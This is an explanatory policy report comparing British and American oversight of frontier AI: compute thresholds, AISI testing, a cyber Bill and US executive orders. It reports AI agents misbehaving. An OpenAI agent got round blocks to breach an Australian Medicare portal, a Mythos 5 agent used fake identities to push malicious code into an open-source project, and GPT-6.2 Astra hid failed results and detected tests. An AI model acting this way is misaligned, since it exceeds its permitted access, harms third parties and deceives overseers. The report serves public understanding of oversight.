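# How the UK and the US regulate frontier AI, and whether a binding international standard is feasible

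## What does it mean to regulate frontier AI, and what makes an international standard binding?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary today. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, analysing documents or operating a computer, whereas older AI programs usually did one. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) takes that statement as the starting point for its survey of the evidence.

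Regulating frontier AI means placing duties on the companies that build frontier models and giving an authority the power to enforce those duties. Neither Britain nor the United States has a general national statute that does this, although both governments test the strongest models before release. Britain tests them through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is not a regulator. The United States tests them through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, and since June 2026 Executive Order 14409 has provided a voluntary framework for government access to new models.

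Few companies can afford to develop frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of the firms that spend this much are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta) or Chinese (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI). Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that most of the leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. British law can set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but it has much less control over a training run in an American data centre.

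### The incidents of 2026

Much of the earlier case for regulation rested on laboratory tests and forecasts. During 2026 OpenAI began to report that its agents had taken unauthorised actions on other people's computers. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

The best-documented case began on 18 June (19 June in Australia), when OpenAI researchers asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model was repeatedly blocked, tried other routes, and gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files and wrote data to the server. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government found evidence that it had accessed personal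 information.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which is based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company wrote to the agency on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. The Australian government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

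The direct damage was slight, but the case exposes two difficulties for any regulator. The model was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so a rule about releases would not have covered it. The company and the server were also in different countries.

Fortune's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) then described the first reports under OpenAI's own disclosure framework. ABC News published *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) later in September. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported cases involving financial, medical and government data, including two that OpenAI rated critical and had taken months to discover or disclose. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, so their number depends on how hard it looked as well as how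 often its agents misbehaved, and a company that publishes nothing may have had just as many.

### Where a rule can apply, and what it can require

A developer first trains a model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and then refines it for particular uses. A rule that applies during the initial training takes effect before the model has a dangerous ability, but also before anyone can measure that ability.

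Next, the company's own staff use the model. Outsiders know little about this internal use, even though this is when AI systems help build and supervise their successors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, therefore includes work on secure infrastructure that would notify outside authorities when internal uses cross regulatory thresholds.

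What a regulator can do after a model is released depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. Customers use a closed model by sending requests to the company's servers, so the company can monitor those requests, add safeguards or withdraw the service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the "weights", the numbers that training adjusts) and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. Any rule requiring the developer to prevent misuse must therefore take effect before the weights are public. Because copies cross borders immediately, the Singapore Consensus treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers in particular are increasingly releasing open-weight models.

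Legislators can choose among six main tools, often in combination.

| Tool | What it requires of the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety procedures and test results | Readers depend on the company's own account |
| Incident reporting | Tell an authority when a model causes, or nearly causes, serious harm | Covers only what the company detects |
| Testing | Let an evaluator look for dangerous abilities, preferably before release | Tests can miss abilities that appear in real use |
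| Licensing | Obtain permission before release or, in some schemes, before training | The authority needs the expertise to judge, and delay is costly |
| Power to halt | Stop training, use or sale when an authority orders it | Comes too late for weights that people have already downloaded |
| Liability | Pay for damage that the model causes | Victims must prove the cause, and payment follows the harm |

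Testing has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a test could miss a dangerous ability. This is an argument against relying on a single examination just before release, when both Britain and the United States concentrate their effort.

Licensing proposals vary in how early they would intervene. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), whose title refers to the international nuclear inspectorate and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, describes a scheme in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky systems. Governments can also influence releases without a licensing statute. In the summer of 2026, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at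 Washington's request, and Anthropic received a government directive to restrict access to two of its models.

The tools also depend on one another. A power to halt is of little use to an authority that does not know what is happening. For twelve weeks, nobody in Canberra could have ordered anything about the Medicare agent because nobody there knew what was happening. Britain has gaps in most of the tools in the table. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, it lacks statutory powers to access models, require incident reports and halt deployment, and its liability rules are inadequate.

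### Compute thresholds

A law on frontier AI has to define which models it covers. Since nobody can measure danger directly, legislators have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, defined in the EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". In practice that means one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that regulatory proposals cite both FLOP, which measures total computation, and FLOPS, or FLOP per second, which measures hardware speed.

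A compute threshold is a rule that applies to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. Under the AI Act the number is 10²⁵. Engineers commonly estimate training compute by multiplying a model's parameters by the tokens (word fragments) in its training data and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

Ten thousand chips, each performing an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about a month for it.

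A model that crosses the European threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings duties to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model as posing such risk on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The American Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

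The reasons for counting FLOP are practical. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), developers can estimate the figure before the model exists, there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, and data centre operators may be able to confirm it. The burden also falls on few firms, since only a handful carry out training runs of this size.

Any fixed compute threshold, however, becomes outdated in two ways. First, frontier training compute doubles about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate it grows tenfold in roughly twenty months, which is the entire gap between the European and American thresholds. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. A threshold that once covered only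 frontier models therefore soon covers many models well behind the frontier. Second, better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computation, so models below the threshold also become more capable. Raising the threshold would fix the first problem but leave more of these capable models below it.

Developers can also get around a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four techniques that earlier researchers identified: refining an existing smaller model, reusing components of other models, expanding a model, and giving a model more computation than is optimal when it answers. Regulators have no independent way to check the figures that companies report. Both *Beyond Training* and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treat the threshold as an easy first filter, after which someone has to examine what the model can do.

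Treaty proposals use thresholds more harshly, to ban some training outright. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and their verification, and separates "strict" thresholds, above which training is forbidden, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Only four of the eight give numbers, and their strict limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of those four limits are below what the largest training runs used in 2025, so a treaty that adopted either would ban training that companies already do routinely.

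### The ladder of legal force

The legal weight of a safety measure depends heavily on the instrument that contains it. A company's own promise carries the least. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each state what the company will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI's, for instance, calls for a halt to further development at its "critical" level until specified safeguards are in place. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Each company can change its own framework, and Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that firms kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

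A political commitment is a written promise between governments that creates no legal obligation. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 is the leading AI example. A government that ignores the declaration may be embarrassed, but no other state can bring a legal claim against it.

Expert bodies write technical standards. For example, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies adopt it by choice, unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory. Politicians who call for a "binding international standard" on AI usually mean a rule that states must follow under international law, rather than a technical standard of this kind.

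A domestic statute binds the companies within its reach. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to be open about their safety practices and to report critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the state's Attorney General seek civil penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into something the public can enforce. The safety framework, previously a company promise, became a legal requirement without much change in its form.

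A treaty is the most binding kind of international standard. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the United States and the EU signed it on the first day. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no limits on how capable a model may be.

### Binding, enforced and effective

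A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out this principle, and the United States, which never ratified the convention, accepts much of it as customary law. A state often has to ratify a treaty after signing it before it takes on the full obligations. An AI treaty among Britain and forty other countries would not bind the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based, unless they joined. Treaties normally do not regulate companies directly, so each party has to apply the rules to its own firms, usually through domestic law.

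"Binding" describes only a rule's legal status. A rule is enforced if somebody detects breaches and penalises them, and it is effective if it changes conduct enough to reduce the danger. A rule can have one of these properties without the others. The Biological Weapons Convention has bound its members since 1975, but it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme while a party to it. Inspectors could enforce a ceiling on training compute perfectly, but it might still fail to reduce the danger if developers reached the same abilities with less compute.

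A commitment can also work without being binding. At Bletchley, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific account of frontier risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) provided it, and a second edition followed the next year. Because that promise required no government or company to give anything up, it is weak evidence that states would honour a voluntary limit on their own developers. Evidence on the effects of the binding laws now in force is also limited. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess in detail how the new requirements in the EU, South Korea and California would affect companies' practices or the risks.

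## How does Britain oversee frontier models without a dedicated law?

Britain has no statute on frontier models. Instead, sector regulators apply existing laws to the ways people use AI, AISI tests the most capable models when their developers agree, and ministers are adding AI powers to a cyber security Bill. In 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government chose to rely on existing regulators and voluntary testing as a first step. Labour promised in 2024 to impose binding rules on the biggest developers but has not yet done so.

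### The 2023 white paper

In March 2023 Sunak's government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a formal policy statement that often precedes legislation). Ministers decided against both an AI law and an AI regulator. They asked existing regulators to apply five non-statutory principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest harmful decisions.

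Under this approach, the rules that apply to a model depend on how people use it. A bank that lets a model decide loan applications answers to the Financial Conduct Authority for its treatment of customers, to the Information Commissioner for its handling of personal data, and to the courts if the model discriminates. Labour ministers have kept this approach. When a peer asked in February 2026 whether the law could cope with AI-related cyber threats, Baroness Lloyd of Effra began her answer by pointing to the data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules that already cover AI systems (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

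Regulators can use existing law against some harms from AI. In January 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into the social network X under the Online Safety Act, after users made sexualised images of real people with its Grok chatbot. Ofcom could act because the images appeared on a type of service it already regulated.

A frontier model fits this scheme badly because it has thousands of uses, and some of its dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, exist before anyone in a regulated industry has bought it. No British regulator has the job of examining the model itself. Sunak's ministers partly acknowledged this gap in February 2024, when they wrote that every country would eventually need legislation for the risks of AI, once people understood those risks better.

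### A testing body instead of a regulator

In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a separate taskforce to understand the risks of the most capable models, and soon appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead it. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley summit, where leading developers agreed that governments should help test models before release. Sunak reasoned that a state could not write sensible laws for a technology it did not understand, so it should first hire people who understood it.

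The developers were slow to allow the testing they had agreed to. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only major company to have allowed anything close to pre-release testing. Access then improved, and by the end of 2024 the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published the results.

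In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on security risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The testing programme changed less than the new name might suggest, because the institute had focused on dangerous abilities from the start. It also continued its research on whether people might lose control of AI systems.

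### Labour's promised law

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech later that month, which set out the government's planned laws, said only that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November 2024 Kyle said that a law would come within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and the institute independent of ministers.

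No dedicated AI Bill appeared in 2025. Ministers considered a broader Bill that would also cover copyright, which caused further delay. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include a standalone AI Bill either, as a commentator quoted by IT Brief UK noted. Ministers and MPs still disagree about whether Britain should legislate alone, and the Commons committee that examined the question found ten gaps in the country's defences.

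Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and soon disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent department. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that the decision put his government under pressure to clarify its funding and strategy for AI and science. Responsibility has since moved towards the centre of government. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, made his main policy statement of the autumn from the Cabinet Office. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister. On 30 November, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair.

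These changes give AI policy more political weight inside Whitehall. They leave the legal position of the developers where it was in 2023.

### How AISI gets a model and what it does with it

An evaluation begins when the developer offers access. The developer and AISI agree which version AISI will see, for how long, and what it must keep confidential. AISI normally uses the model through the developer's servers and does not receive the weights. For some tests the developer supplies a version with fewer safeguards, because when a model refuses to answer, testers learn little about what it could do if someone bypassed the refusal.

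Ministers have to keep negotiating to maintain this access. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told the Commons in October that ministers had spent several weeks working with the developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks ran from a gathering of AI companies hosted by the King at Dumfries House to the United Nations General Assembly. They succeeded, and by October AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But a regulator with a statutory right of entry would not have needed the talks, and the US government's part in them suggests that a company's consent may no longer be enough.

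AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. They test models on tasks in fields where a capable system could do great damage, chiefly hacking, biology and chemistry. They also test whether a model could act on its own in ways that escape human control. The hacking tasks range from short puzzles to attacks on simulated company networks. AISI has also studied whether novices do better at biology laboratory work with a model's help. Separate teams try to break models' safeguards by looking for "jailbreaks", requests phrased or structured so that the model answers questions it should refuse. AISI has published Inspect, the software that runs many of its tests, for other researchers to use.

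Developers see AISI's test results first and can fix weak safeguards before launch, while the public sees only a selection. AISI publishes reports on some individual models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing. In every system they examined, testers found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, but finding one was getting harder. For biological misuse, it took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The report was more cautious about loss of control. The House of Lords Library quotes its finding that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control "are improving", and adds that nobody knows how fast they will advance or whether AI systems would use them.

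If a company refuses access, AISI cannot demand the model, postpone the launch or fine anyone. It can tell ministers, and once the model is public, it can test the model as any customer could, or download it if the weights are open. If AISI does get access and concludes that the model is too dangerous to release, the company can disagree and release it anyway.

Supporters of the voluntary system can argue that companies receive free testing from specialists who can draw on the intelligence agencies' knowledge, while AISI sees models early without the legal arguments that a compulsory power would invite. The record since 2024 gives this some support. But companies are least likely to cooperate if they have something to hide or little interest in the British government's goodwill, such as a foreign developer that posts its weights online. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment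 Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, the government is now considering whether to make testing before deployment a legal requirement.

### The cyber tests of July 2026

Last summer, between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran hacking tests on agents built from two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had tools, login credentials and internet access, and AISI ran them with reduced safeguards. eWeek reports that AISI recorded 19 actions it had not authorised, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%.

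In the most serious case, an agent powered by Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, software that volunteers maintain in public and that other programs may depend on. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created false online identities and tried to persuade one of them to approve the code. AISI identified no real-world harm from this or the other actions.

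Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. These counts are a poor basis for ranking the models, because the actions are concentrated in a few runs and one agent that goes badly off course can add several to the total. A fair comparison would need the same tasks and the same number of attempts for each model. The results also do not measure how often ordinary customers would see such behaviour, since customers get the full safeguards. They do show that a current model can combine research, impersonation and persuasion against real people when its task did not call for it.

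They also show that AISI, a British government laboratory, had not sealed off its own tests. Five weeks after the Medicare breach, it let agents reach members of the public over the internet. Parliament will have reason to set rules for how AISI contains frontier models if it gives AISI a right to examine all of them.

### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors set out their view of the risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham asked them to publish it, and they did so the next day, as he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the panel of senior MPs that questions prime ministers.

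Part of their evidence concerns hacking. AISI measures the length of a task by the time a human expert would need for it, and tracks the longest tasks that models can complete alone. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and that the strongest models since then have improved faster still. The difference compounds quickly. Over a year, the two rates give

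2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 and 2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3,

so tasks that would have become not quite three times longer become more than five times longer. Test tasks often lack a human defender who notices the intrusion and responds, so these figures probably overstate what a model could do against a well-guarded network. Many networks are not well guarded, though. Woollacott also reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Greater awareness may explain some of that rise, since victims now look for signs of AI.

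*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two figures on the use of AI in AI research, which the directors took from the companies. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Neither figure measures scientific progress. OpenAI's measures how much computing the agents used, so a failed experiment counts as much as a successful one that used the same amount. Anthropic's depends on what the company means by "led". Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for the definition to explain, unless Anthropic changed it during that time.

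The directors worry about what happens if this continues. As AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, new models arrive sooner and evaluators have less time for each one. People at the company also see less of the work directly and rely more on other AI systems to check it. According to Faisal, the directors believe that capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain" about this.

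They were firmer about safety methods. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports their judgement that current methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. According to Faisal, they also told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. This means that the apparent safety of a developer's present model is not good evidence that a much stronger one will be safe, though the methods may still work.

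AISI's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, lends some support to the judgement. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. It also did poorly as a reviewer itself. When it read transcripts that contained known safety violations, it missed the violations in 19% of cases. When it could also see the chain of thought, the running notes that a model writes as it works through a problem, it missed them in 51%. One would expect the extra information to help, but perhaps the notes contained plausible excuses that the reviewer accepted. The result is a problem for companies that plan to have AI systems supervise one another.

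In 85% of runs, Astra suspected it was being tested, so the weakness in testing that Bengio and colleagues described now affects AISI's own evaluations of a leading model.

Burnham responded partly with more funding. The Budget provided another £500 million, on top of £200 million in the last Spending Review (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). AISI will get only some of it, because it also covers AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and local councils. Narayan reported that two pilot programmes had already used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 government departments.

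Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also said that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. A larger budget lets AISI test more models more thoroughly, but it doesn't give AISI the power to compel a company that refuses to cooperate.

### The AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

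The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, comes closest to creating a new power over AI developers, although ministers drafted it for another purpose. Since 2018, the Network and Information Systems Regulations have required operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, health care and drinking water, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the Bill extends direct regulation under this regime to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and "critical suppliers" that regulators designate one by one. It also requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours and increases fines.

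The original Bill contained little on AI. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate* records the minister telling MPs that the Bill's scope was "tight" because the government had chosen to concentrate on services whose failure would threaten lives. Howse (2026), in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*, reported that parliamentarians complained in July 2026 of an "AI-shaped hole" in the Bill. According to Computer Weekly, an amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, backed by the campaign group Control AI, would let the government shut down data centres if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

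Ministers settled on a milder amendment. On 12 October Narayan said they were considering how the Bill could improve protection against AI-enabled attacks and loss of control, such as by identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI risk across organisations, and investigating incidents so that others could learn from them. The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government establish how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again.

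Soon afterwards, Smith (2026) gave a much more alarming description of the new clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writing that it would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. By this account, officials would have very broad discretion to inspect companies and test their platforms, could require developers to test their own models, and could penalise those that refused.

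The two descriptions can be reconciled, because one concerns where a company may be located and the other concerns what brings it within the law. In Smith's example, if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could come within the Bill as a critical supplier. A developer in San Francisco could therefore face British inspections, but only if a British essential service relied on its model. A developer whose models played no part in those services would have no duties under the clause.

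How much this limits the power depends on how widely essential services use frontier models, and they use them more every month. It also depends on what counts as a supplier. Under the Bill as introduced, a regulator could designate a company only if it directly supplied an essential service (or one of the regulated IT firms), and if an incident affecting its systems could cause disruption that significantly affected the economy or daily life. OpenAI or Anthropic could meet that test through a contract with a power company. The developer of an open-weight model is a harder case, since a power company can download the model without dealing with its maker. Smith believes the Bill could cover such developers too. If so, the government would have legal authority over companies in Hangzhou or Beijing that have no British office, staff or revenue, but little practical means of making them pay a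 fine.

Smith's main objection is that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on early access to foreign models, which new duties could delay. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These figures give her case limited support. Britain had no frontier AI law, so other rules or the companies' own commercial choices must explain its 7%. The EU does have such a law, the AI Act, but it may account for only part of the four-percentage-point gap between the EU and Britain. Her complaint about procedure is stronger, because the government added the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which left Parliament about a week to examine it.

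Parliament will have further chances, because the clause leaves much of the detail for later. Telecompaper reports that a consultation with industry will follow, along with secondary legislation, which is regulations that ministers make under powers in an Act. MPs can usually accept or reject these regulations but not amend them. The regulations will largely determine what developers must do, so the clause will have little effect on any company until they are in force.

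The Bill has progressed slowly. It ran out of time in the parliamentary session that ended in April 2026, and the government carried it over to the next one (Osborne Clarke, *Cyber security*, 2026). In November, a House of Lords committee said that it still fell short of the security standards the country needs. The legislation has been in development for more than five years (Martin, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026), but the Bill had still not become law at the start of December.

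By then hackers, probably using AI tools, had exposed another gap in the Bill with a late November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits. The Bill's duties do not cover government services of that kind. The Prime Minister's Office has promised a further amendment that will commit ministers to reviewing whether the duties should cover them.

The more important limit for frontier AI is timing. The clause applies once a model has become part of an essential service, or when something has gone wrong there. It does not require developers to show AISI a model before release. Since no essential service had bought the OpenAI model behind the Medicare breach, the clause would probably not have covered it.

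## How did US federal policy move from a light touch to control over releases?

US policy initially had more legal force than Britain's. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and for almost a year and a half the government relied on developers' cooperation. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and officials began to decide which customers would get new models first.

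Congress passed no general law on frontier models in those years, so both presidents relied on existing powers. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. It can place duties on a private company only if a statute authorizes them, and much of the dispute about American policy is over whether such a statute exists.

### Biden's reporting rule and its repeal

Biden's order, Executive Order 14110, relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to report the training run, its measures to protect the weights from theft, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations a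 second had to report those as well. At that speed a cluster reaches the general threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 12 days. The rule on clusters therefore told officials who would soon be able to train a reportable model.

These duties gave officials information but no power to stop a release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, counts only two main categories of regulation on AI and cloud companies in Biden's order. It calls both small compared with what Trump's officials have since built. The order also had little time to work, because Trump revoked it in January 2025 and the largest training runs probably didn't pass 10²⁶ FLOP until that year.

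Biden's Commerce Department had also founded the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that these agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for publishing the results.

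The Trump administration kept the institute, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, four months after Britain renamed its own institute. He presented the change as a break with regulation. CAISI continued to test models under voluntary agreements, focusing on hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and the abilities of Chinese models. In July, Trump's AI Action Plan called for agencies to remove rules that slowed the industry, but also assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

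Two other decisions from 2025 were closer to a light touch. In May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list. In December Trump signed an order against state AI laws.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but did not put it on general sale because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first. InfoQ (2026) reported that Mythos had found 23,019 issues by June, including 6,202 of high or critical severity.

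Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) adds that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Organisations often take days or weeks to install a fix after a flaw becomes public, so an attacker who can write an exploit in half an hour has nearly all of that time to use it.

The same ability helps whoever gets it first. If banks and power companies get the model a month before criminals do, they can close many of the holes criminals would use. Which customers get a model first therefore became a security question, and Trump's officials built their policy around it.

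According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the administration rejected a May draft that gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The signed order set the limit at 30 days and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns defending government networks and essential services. Section 3 contains the provisions on frontier models. The Federal Register reproduces the full text in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

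Section 3 applies to a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define. Agencies must develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide what result makes a model covered. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the American military, decides whether a model is covered.

Developers could avoid Biden's threshold by using less computation, but they cannot avoid a test of ability that way. Because the test is secret, however, they cannot predict its result, whereas they could work out in advance whether Biden's threshold applied. The order also leaves out some dangerous models, such as one that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

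The order calls for a voluntary framework for covered models. Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners, who get early access in order to protect essential services.

*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, an essay by Heath in Just Security, points out that the 30 days precede a model's release to partners, though press reports often described them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on the time between the partner release and general sale, so a model could stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely.

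The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. They consult the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cyber security), the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department through NIST. The order does not name CAISI, although CAISI had the most experience of testing models with their developers. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says that, days after the signing, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

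Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order provides no penalty for developers that don't take part. The Congressional Research Service said the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers declined to participate, officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks.

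### The export-control directive of June 2026

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests related to hacking). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

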